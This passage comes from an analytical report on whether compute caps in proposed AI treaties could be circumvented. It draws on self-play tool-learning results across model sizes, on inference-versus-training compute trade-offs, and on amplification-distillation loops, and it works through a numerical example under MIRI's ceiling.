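Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size more directly in *Tool-R0* by running the same loop on models of different sizes. The models learned to call tools, which means turning a request, such as one to book a flight, into an exact command for a piece of software. The proposer writes a request, a list of tools and a command meant to be correct, and the solver has to produce the same command. Simple rules check that the proposer's command is well formed and uses a listed tool, but nothing outside the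 model checks that it is the right command, so the loop is mostly closed.

The table shows average scores on five tests of tool use:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.9 | 47.8 |
| 3 billion | 44.0 | 48.5 |

When the researchers continued to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the largest was still improving at the end. R-Zero and Absolute Zero showed a similar pattern.

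However, the smaller models also had more to gain at the start. The smallest model scored only 1.6% on one of the tests before training, so some of its early improvement may have come from learning the required format. After three rounds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was within a point of the largest one, which had started 19 points ahead. Five rounds are also too few to rule out that the largest model would have levelled off a little later.

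Acikgoz and colleagues also found that the proposer and the solver needed separate parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 30.4 when both roles shared one set, compared with 47.8 when each had its own. This would matter more under a cap, because separate parameters mean training two models, and Aguirre's rule would count both.

A capped developer could try much larger models than the experiments so far have used. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a given amount of pretraining compute produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 10²⁴ FLOP would suit a model with about 90 billion parameters, 30 times the size of the largest in *Tool-R0*. Aguirre's cap would suit one with almost 3 trillion. Bailey and colleagues expect their method to work better in larger models, because a larger proposer should write better problems, but they tested only one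 size.

Developers have reason to choose a smaller model than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because smaller models take less compute to run and a loop runs its model many times. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to their Chinchilla size.

This can go too far. He cites an estimate by de Vries that the critical size is around 30% of the Chinchilla size, which would be about 27 billion parameters under MIRI's cap. He also cites research that found that models below a certain size cannot learn rare and complex tasks, even from unlimited data, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. A loop that depends on ever harder problems would be especially likely to run into this limit.

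### Can longer running time replace size?

A capped model can also use more computation on each answer after training ends. MIRI's treaty would not cap this computation, and Aguirre's scheme limits only its speed. Scher and colleagues say that an invention that made much better use of running time or fine-tuning would be a major risk to their agreement, partly because there might be little warning.

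Ruiloba Portilla examined how far computation used to run a model can already replace computation used to train it. He grouped published test results by each model's training computation and the number of tokens it wrote during the test. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens in total, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes 10 to 100 times as much compute at inference, and both factors fall within that range. Counting tokens probably overstates the increase in FLOP, since a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and needs fewer operations per token.

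The exchange works only up to a point, because scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period he studied. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. The number of tokens that models could use productively generally grew over time, so the limit is not fixed. His data is sparse and comes mostly from science and mathematics tests, and the models differ in much more than training computation.

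OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because the company released them on the same date. The smaller took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is below MIRI's ceiling, and the larger took about nine times as much, which is above it. The larger model scored higher at every token budget.

On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons are rough because each rests on only two settings per model. But the larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder tests, so extra running time would probably help a capped model least on harder tasks.

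Longer running time could matter more if the model then trained on the results. The philosopher Toby Ord has warned that this cycle of amplification and distillation could undermine limits on training computation. Ruiloba Portilla finds the evidence circumstantial. Companies now build small models that need little compute to run, as the cycle requires, but public data does not show whether anyone is repeating it successfully.

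He estimates that the cost of running a broad set of tests at a given level of capability falls about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Only part of that fall would help under a cap, because smaller models and shorter answers reduce the number of FLOP but cheaper chips do not.

Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model in the worked example uses 25 times as many tokens to match the answers of a model trained with ten times the computation, and then trains on a short version of each answer. Each kept token takes (6 + 50) × P, or about 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP, so the developer could train on about 170 billion such tokens under MIRI's ceiling. At 4 billion tokens a round, as in DeepSeek's distillation, that is about 40 rounds, or 14 under the post-training ceiling. Most of the closed loops described earlier stopped improving within five rounds, so they would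 have levelled off long before reaching the cap.
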